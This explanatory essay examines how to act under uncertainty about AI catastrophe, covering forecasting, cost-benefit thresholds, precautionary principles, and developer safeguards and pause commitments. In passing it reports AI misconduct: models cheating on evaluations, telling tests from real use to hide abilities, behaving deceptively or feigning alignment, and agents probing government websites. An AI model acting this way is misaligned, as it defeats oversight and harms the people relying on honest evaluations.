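Sceptics sometimes draw the opposite lesson from the past, arguing that we should ignore the latest warning because earlier AI models that people worried about turned out to be safe. Alexander calls this the generalized anti-caution argument and answers it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

In Alexander's example, people worry first about AI trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. The first two turn out to be safe, and critics conclude that the worriers are oversensitive. Alexander compares this to a doctor who gives a patient larger and larger doses of an experimental drug. The patient's survival so far doesn't show that the next dose is safe, because any drug is lethal at a high enough dose. Similarly, there were many false rumours that Fidel Castro was dying before he died in 2016, aged 90.

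Readers asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless, and one of them answered with a calculation. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen during the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. If nothing has happened after 990 days, the chance that it will happen in the remaining 10 days has fallen to about 50%. So false alarms are evidence against a prediction, but very weak evidence at first.

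All of the remaining 50% falls in the last ten days, so although it is now less likely to happen at all, the chance that it happens tomorrow has risen from 0.1% on the first day to about 5%. This works only if you know that it must happen within a fixed period if it happens at all. If the chance were 0.1% a day with no end date, days without the event would never raise the chance for tomorrow.

For AI, nobody knows the range, or whether there is a dangerous level at all. The drug comparison assumes there is one, which many sceptics deny. So although it shows that false alarms are weak evidence of safety, it gives no independent reason to think that AI is dangerous.

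Other readers thought that safe steps can be better evidence than Alexander allows. One pointed out that death usually has symptoms. If doctors examine an old man and find him healthy, he is less likely to die next month than the average man of his age. Similarly, if dangerous AI would first cause smaller accidents, a long period without any would be reassuring. Some such accidents had happened by 2026, including the Hugging Face incident, so sceptics can't make much use of this argument. Another reader argued that each generation of AI gives people practice and better tools for controlling the next. This is plausible if the older systems are trustworthy and their owners cooperate, but someone replied that rival companies and armies may be using AI systems against each other.

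False alarms should also reduce our trust in the people who raised them, especially if they were confident. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe, and another gives 1%. If we trusted both equally and the model turns out to be safe, we should now trust the second about ten times as much as the first. If the first had said 2%, we would have learned almost nothing about which of them to trust.

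The sceptic therefore needs a record of confident predictions of catastrophe that failed. When a reader of Alexander's post asked for an example, the person who had appealed to such failures admitted having no idea where to find one. Hubinger's forecast won't become an example soon. If he spreads a 10% chance of catastrophe evenly over ten years, he gives the first year a 99% chance of passing safely, and a safe year should lower his estimate for the rest of the decade only to about 9%.

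### Why milestones say little about catastrophe

People who forecast AI milestones well disagree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' accuracy on questions that had already resolved with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

A catastrophe depends on much more than AI's capabilities. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad gold medal showed some understanding of how fast AI learns mathematics, but this is little evidence that they know how AI acquires goals or how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

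Forecasts about alignment are also much harder to check. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that test scores and revenue can be graded precisely, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because we can only examine records in which humanity survived. Forecasts of smaller disasters could eventually provide a track record, but the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and several of the main AI questions are again about milestones. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have been less wrong about AI progress, but we still won't know which group was more accurate about extinction.

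## How should the costs of error affect what we do?

People often have to act before they know whether something is true, and how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A hiker who is 95% sure that a mushroom is edible should not eat it, but being 95% sure that the afternoon will stay dry is enough for her to leave her umbrella at home.

For the same reason, it can be worth taking a precaution against a catastrophe we think is unlikely, and even a catastrophe we think is quite likely doesn't justify every proposed precaution.

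### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that we should demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

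Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis and someone must decide how much evidence is enough. One could object that scientists can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner's answer is that anyone who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so must still have decided that the evidence for it was enough. This isn't very convincing, since someone can be 10% confident of rain without accepting any hypothesis about probabilities.

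The philosopher Heather Douglas made a better case in 2000, pointing out that scientists make judgement calls before they reach a probability. Pathologists who examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, and leaving them out makes it more likely that people will go on being poisoned. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that science shouldn't even aim to be free of values.

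AI evaluators face similar choices. METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It published a separate time horizon for each way of counting it, so readers who fear one mistake more than the other can choose between them.

Forecasters can do the same by reporting what they believe and leaving whoever makes the decision to weigh the costs of error. Otherwise, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, an unsure forecaster may report the higher end of her range to be safe. If a minister then acts on weak evidence because the stakes are high, he counts the same costs a second time.

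According to premise 3 of the argument from uncertainty, one should not accept a claim that rests on an unknown. Inductive risk is a problem for this premise because the premise sets one standard for every purpose, although a small research grant needs much less support than a worldwide ban. Companies that release a powerful model also rely on the claim that it is safe enough, which may depend on the same unknown.

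### The break-even probability

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost *L* and has probability *p* if we do nothing. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. Our expected loss is *pL* without the precaution and C + (1 − r)pL with it. The precaution pays if the second figure is smaller, which means

p > C / (rL)

If *C* is 1, *L* is 1,000 and *r* is 0.1, the threshold is 1%. Someone who is 98% sure there will be no catastrophe should then take the precaution.

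| Cost (C) | Loss (L) | Share of risk removed (r) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

In the last row the precaution hardly works, so we would break even by taking it only if the catastrophe were certain.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the quartiles for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. About three quarters of those researchers should accept a precaution that is justified when the risk is at least 1%, but only about half should accept a more burdensome one that is justified only when the risk is at least 10%. One of Hanania's readers comments that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies.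 That is true of the first precaution, but only the 17% chance would justify the second.

Another of his readers points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. But the *p* in the formula is the risk without the precaution. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk would be 10% without a certain treaty and zero with it, and that governments are 80% likely to sign. She will say the risk is 2%. Anyone who uses her 2% to argue against the treaty has misunderstood her, because she lowered it to reflect the chance that governments will sign.

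A precaution can also create risk. If it adds a probability *a* of an equally bad catastrophe, it pays only when

p > C / (rL) + a / r

In the first example, an added risk of 0.1% raises the threshold from 1% to 2%, and an added risk of 1% raises it to 11%. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it. If they are right, a rule that leaves powerful AI to a handful of companies or governments could have a large *a*, while stockpiling vaccines has a much smaller one.

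The people who decide may also use the wrong *L*. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that those who carry most of the risk from AI aren't making the decisions, and compares the situation to that of bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. If a developer would bear the whole cost of a precaution but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, its own threshold for acting is 10% when everyone else's is 1%, so it could refuse to act even if it agreed with its critics about every probability.

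### When a wider spread means more damage

In these calculations only the average probability matters, so two people with the same average should make the same choice, however unsure each of them is. Their uncertainty does matter if damage grows faster than AI capability.

Suppose that damage equals the square of capability, and that our best guess for capability is 1. If we are certain of that, we expect damage of 1. If capability is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but damage will be either 0 or 4, with an average of 2. In general, if capability *X* has mean μ and standard deviation σ,

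E[X²] = μ² + σ²

Greater uncertainty raises expected damage, even for pessimists, except when there is a single danger threshold. In that case, a pessimist who becomes less sure that AI will cross the threshold should expect less damage.

Economists and climate scientists have used this kind of reasoning about global warming. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that we have too little data to rule out extreme warming. Under his assumptions, as warming becomes more severe, its probability falls so slowly and its harm grows so fast that the expected loss is infinite. William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions, including that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero.

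*Scientific Uncertainty and Climate Change* (2014), by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, defends the more modest claim that if each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before, greater uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide raises the expected damage, even if the best guess stays the same. They were answering people who thought uncertainty about the climate was a reason to delay cutting emissions, an argument close to the one from uncertainty about AI.

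The comparison with AI fails in at least three ways. First, extra warming brings few large benefits, but more capable AI might cure diseases or make everyone much richer. If benefits also grow with the square of capability, uncertainty raises both expected benefits and expected harms, and adds more to whichever was already larger. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists both extreme opportunities and extreme risks among the typical features of new technologies.

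Benefits may not keep growing like that, because a second fortune usually adds less to a person's life than the first. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe a model by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In that model, whether people should use AI depends heavily on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can benefit them.

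The damage curve must also flatten eventually, because AI can't kill more people than there are. A forecaster who already expects the worst would then lower her estimate of the damage if she became less certain. Finally, climate scientists can check their models against physics and past climates, whereas nobody has measured how the damage from AI grows with its capability. That damage grows with the square of capability is an assumption, though a fairly natural one for the early part of the curve.

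### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Someone with an imprecise credence has no single probability to compare with the threshold. If her range is 0.1% to 30% and the threshold is 1%, the precaution is worth taking at some probabilities she considers reasonable but not at others.

One rule for such cases is *maximin expected utility*. She works out the expected result of each option at every probability in her range, finds the worst one, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. With the earlier numbers (C = 1, L = 1,000, r = 0.1), the expected losses are:

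| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 300 |
| Take the precaution | 1.9 | 271 |

Under the rule, she should take the precaution, because 271 is less than 300. This seems sensible, since she risks wasting 0.9 to save 29. She would reach the same decision by weighting the best and worst cases, as long as the worst case got at least about 3% of the weight.

But the maximin rule makes her act exactly like someone who is sure that the risk is 30%. Her decision also depends on which possible harms she includes. Suppose she admits that the precaution might itself add a 0% to 5% risk of catastrophe. The precaution's worst expected loss then rises to 321, and under the rule she should now do nothing. She and an opponent can therefore both follow the rule and reach opposite decisions just because they imagine different things going wrong.

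*Precautionary principles* are a less mathematical way to choose. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends avoiding the worst outcome only when we lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face outcomes that we couldn't accept. He takes these conditions from John Rawls, and adds that the threats must be realistic, so that we don't have to guard against everything we can imagine.

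AI clearly satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and arguably the one about missing probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person with a good income might not care much about what AI could add to her life, but someone with an incurable disease may have no safe option. Whether AI meets the requirement of realism also depends on the original dispute, because Jerry Kaplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether extinction by AI is a realistic threat.

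The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), criticises stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. He thinks they forbid every option, since even regulation can cause serious harm. In his view, such a principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, someone who wants to stop AI research as a precaution may not have considered the patients who would die waiting for a drug that the research could have helped develop. Sunstein does support a narrower principle for possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the drawbacks of the precautions.

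### Waiting and learning

If we expect to learn more, it can be worth keeping our options open. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, an average of about 5%. Suppose also that a ban would lose us 20 units of value and halve the risk of losing 1,000, so that it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. Banning now is then worth about 5 units on average. If research could first reveal which risk we face, we could ban only in the dangerous case, where the ban is worth 30. The average would rise to 15, so the research would be worth about 10.

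This favours waiting before we impose a ban, but only if the catastrophe is unlikely to happen while we wait. In this example, waiting is better as long as less than about 39% of the risk falls in the waiting period. Banning at once might still be best if we can easily lift the ban later, since we would then lose only what we gave up while it was in force.

Sceptics and worriers can therefore both argue for waiting to learn more, sceptics before passing laws and worriers before building more powerful AI. Extinction can't be reversed, so the worriers have the better claim when the risk is substantial. But laws can also be hard to repeal, and approving a drug later doesn't help a patient who has already died for lack of it.

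The safety researcher Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks we should probably slow down now, until we have the security and governance to stop AI development later when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His argument doesn't require so high an estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could still want the ability to stop development, because without it nobody could act on new evidence of danger.

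Acemoglu and Lensman study how slowly a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, after 20 years on average. The damage in each affected sector would be between one and five times what the sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back.

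As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more optimistic. If μ(t) is the probability of an eventual disaster after *t* years without one, then

μ(t) / (1 − μ(t)) = 0.25 × e^(−0.05t)

The probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

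A more productive technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and its benefits last so long that a short delay barely reduces them. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, if a technology's output grows by 3.8% a year, its output a century from now would still count for about 82% as much as today's, compared with about 25% if it grows by 2.6%.

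If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage makes it best to wait longer before adopting the technology, even when the expected damage is small. This is one of the clearest reasons to think that uncertainty about how bad AI could be should make us more careful. They add that private companies, which ignore some of the damage they do to others, will adopt it too fast.

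The figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to take literally. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, to allow for harms short of extinction, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their other inputs are. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If people learn mostly from using AI, delay also slows learning. Gans (2024) examines this link in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Learning from use makes sense for harms that we can survive and correct, such as biased hiring software, but not for harms that could kill everyone.

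### Pascal's wager

Critics sometimes compare the case for AI precautions to an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He said that if there is any chance that God exists, we should try to believe, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. If this reasoning works, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough catastrophe.

The comparison with Pascal is unfair to someone who puts the risk at several percent. People insure their houses against fires much less likely than that, and nobody accuses them of following Pascal. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for action even though its writer's credence in doom is "only a few percent". One of the replies puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at around one in ten million, and the objection has more force against acting on that estimate.

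Even that risk might justify a little spending. A precaution that removed a tenth of it would save, on average, 82 of the 8.2 billion people alive today. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than American regulators use, this is worth $820 million. That would pay for a decent research programme but not for a ban on advanced AI.

The bigger difficulty is that we wouldn't know whether the precaution helped. If it added a risk of just one in 100 million, that would cancel the benefit, and nobody can predict the effects of a policy that precisely. Pascal's critics made a similar point when they asked what would happen if another god punished people for believing in Pascal's. But if the risk were 10%, the same precaution would have to add more than one percentage point of risk to do more harm than good, and we can at least argue sensibly about whether it would.

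If we count everyone who might live in the future, *L* becomes enormous and the term C/(rL) shrinks almost to zero. But the threshold never falls below a/r, because an equally bad catastrophe caused by the precaution would harm future generations just as much. High stakes make the cost of a precaution less important, but we still need to show that the precaution reduces the risk.

### What restriction costs and whether it works

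Restrictions can do harm even before they come into force. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. Some of the missing implants might have spared people years of pain, though others might never have worked. These losses belong in *C*, but they are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients would have benefited.

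Attention is also limited, and Harford worries that AI distracts us from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He reports AI-generated forecasts that put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a billion deaths by 2050 at 8.5% from any cause and below 5% from AI. On those figures, at least 3.5 percentage points of the risk come from something other than AI. A precaution against AI that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but a government might do more good by spending the same money on preventing pandemics. Some measures, such as disease surveillance, help with both risks.

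Tyler Cowen objects that we can't choose to stand still, which in the formula means that *r* is tiny. If one country stops building AI while its rivals carry on, stopping might remove only a thousandth of the risk. With the costs used earlier, its threshold would then be 100%.

This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but it depends on politics, not on how likely a catastrophe is. It is much weaker against an agreement among all the leading countries, if they could enforce one. Other precautions don't require anyone to stop, including alignment research, which Cowen himself supports. He is right that we should compare each precaution with what would happen without it, since the world won't stay as it was before AI. But if change is certain, we also have more reason to prepare for it.

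### A mathematician decides how worried to be

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, described trying to get from not knowing to a reasonable degree of worry (Gowers 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). He begins with Jacob Tsimerman, who announced immediately after receiving his own Fields Medal that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September Tsimerman set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel.

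Gowers wasn't an expert and didn't share Tsimerman's level of concern. He joined the panel because, he said, "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it". With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem, and he agreed with Tsimerman that mathematicians have suitable training. This is a good example of uncertainty justifying research rather than a ban. Joining a panel takes little effort, and what its members learn could change much larger decisions.

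Tsimerman also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but how hard that would be depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 10%, mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of it. If it is 0.38%, the median estimate of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, they would have to remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from better theory. He believes that an international treaty to slow down AI would do far more for safety, especially in the short term, but he wants everyone to help.

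Gowers admits that he long avoided the subject because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once refused to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. In both cases, he avoided finding out whether a belief was true because of what he would feel he had to do if it was. Other people may avoid the subject of AI risk for the same reason, in which case their calm is not evidence that the risk is small.

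Until recently climate change had been his "anxiety of choice". His approach changed partly because he noticed how shallow his objections to the case for worry had been. He pictures the debate as layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, and the next contains the replies to those. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never published. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now considers this a bottom-layer argument, and thinks Yudkowsky had no interest in hearing it again.

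He has since read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He had also not known some of the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident. Even so, he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons find the replies to those reasons and answer them.

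That is a fair request, and it applies equally to people who are certain of doom. But we can't tell from the layers how worried to be. A standard reply can be wrong, and the side with more replies may just have spent more time on the subject, as Sempere suspected of the AI safety community. Someone who learns that her favourite objection has an answer should become less confident that the risk is negligible, to a degree that depends on how good the answer is.

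## What have developers and governments done when they could not tell?

Since May 2025, AI companies have repeatedly added safeguards to a model because they couldn't show that it was harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, after tests failed to rule out that new models could help novices develop biological weapons. These companies treated not knowing what a model could do as a reason to act. But the safeguards cost little compared with holding the model back. Companies have mostly taken expensive steps only after something went wrong.

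### Two decisions about biology

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. It also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below the threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company.

According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models in Anthropic's internal tests of advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was not good enough at this to make a difference, but in May 2025 it could not tell whether Opus 4 was. It released Opus 4 anyway, with the protections it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

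Some of these protections make the model harder to misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Others make the model harder to steal. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems. A thief limited to one megabyte a second would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, and someone might notice in that time.

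Anthropic said the classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and admitted that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. It could remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 didn't need them, and it would get practice at running them before a more dangerous model arrived.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the system's biological capability "High", which OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and the test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while its predecessor o3 averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent scored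 below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI reasoned that each new model was only a little better than the last, but that several small improvements could together cross the threshold. This is sensible, because a company that compared each model only with the one before might never see a change large enough to act on. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be intended to help make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for experts to review. Most of the burden therefore fell on biologists with innocent questions. A few weeks later OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

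### What novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later evidence on whether these safeguards were necessary. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Opus 4, with their safety classifiers switched off.

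The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got that far. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

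This is some evidence that Opus 4 would have been safe enough without its classifiers, but not strong evidence, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds of success. It would find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubled those odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. If you had thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the trial's result would still leave about a 40% chance that AI doubles the odds. The exact counts lower this somewhat, since the AI group did slightly worse.

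The trial also leaves out several ways AI might help an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. They were also novices, whereas the experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience.

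AI makes a much larger difference when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 novices lacked practical skill more than information. Better AI instruction or laboratory robots might partly make up for that.

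### Astra

The same doubt arose about computer hacking on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

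OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. It had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release, and says that the stricter standards caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

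This time the doubt lasted only 25 days. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests with experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a web page was enough to let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI had already restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. It decided to release Astra but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

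Waiting for proof would have meant running a very capable hacking system under weaker controls for almost four more weeks, so the precaution was justified. We still can't tell whether the 2025 safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were needed. That doesn't make adopting them a mistake, because their burden was far smaller than the harm they might have prevented.

### If-then commitments

These decisions all followed plans the companies had made in advance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, or delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must prevent ordinary users from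 easily getting that help.

Karnofsky points out that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is close. A sceptic who thinks that current methods will soon stall should expect the condition never to be met, and so should expect the commitment to impose almost no burden. Governments have also adopted parts of the approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

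An if-then commitment works only if somebody detects the capability in time. If a capability doubles every four months and a developer tests for it every six, the model may be at 2.8 times the danger threshold by the time a test detects it. If the protections then take another six months to build, the model may be at eight times the threshold before they are ready. The developer therefore has to set the threshold well below the level that is actually dangerous, or build the protections early, as Anthropic did.

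Tests can also miss a capability, since a score shows at best the minimum a model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) add that companies set quite different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

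The commitment may also apply too late. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model doesn't prevent harm the model causes before release. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers in July 2026 would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but the agents were in an internal test where those safeguards weren't running.

If a company applies safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger, an inconclusive test is enough to trigger them, which solves part of the detection problem. But once models pass every easy test, the company can't rule the danger out for any new model, and the rule no longer distinguishes dangerous models from the rest. The company then has to keep its safeguards on permanently, fund better tests, or change the rule. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected.

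A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that people have in effect already changed the rules. Its example is a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and nobody paused development. Perhaps people in 2020 knew less and would have expected a deceptive model to be far more dangerous than today's are, but a commitment made in advance is meant to prevent people from finding such reasons to continue once they have more to lose by stopping.

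### Pledges to pause

GovAI explains that under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published risk reports and a safety roadmap, and lists separately what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

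Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but noted that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. A company that pauses alone may remove very little risk, but if every company makes its pause depend on its rivals, none will pause, even when test results are very worrying.

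In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), addressed this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

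Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press reports that the pause followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It contains no agreement to slow down. Amodei had asked for coordination while the danger was still uncertain, but most of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents.

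### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same uncertainty with less information. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In the biology trial, for example, almost eight months passed between the first day and the publication of the results. If AI capabilities double every four months, as METR's time horizons roughly have, models were by then about four times as capable as the ones in the trial. Time horizons measure work on computers, so the figure for laboratory biology could be quite different. A government that waited for the results would have learned mostly about models that companies had already replaced.

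Deciding on responses before the evidence arrives can reduce the dilemma. Transformer describes a proposal by several prominent researchers for a blueprint that sets out which policies to adopt under which conditions, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm. This is an if-then commitment for governments, and it has the same weakness, because somebody still has to notice that the condition has occurred.

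Many governments instead rank risks by likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this can work badly when likelihoods are unknown. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 would be above that threshold if it were spread evenly over the period, at about one in 20,000 a year, but most of it lies beyond the two-year limit. Even a highly ranked risk can surprise the people who prepared for it. Influenza topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

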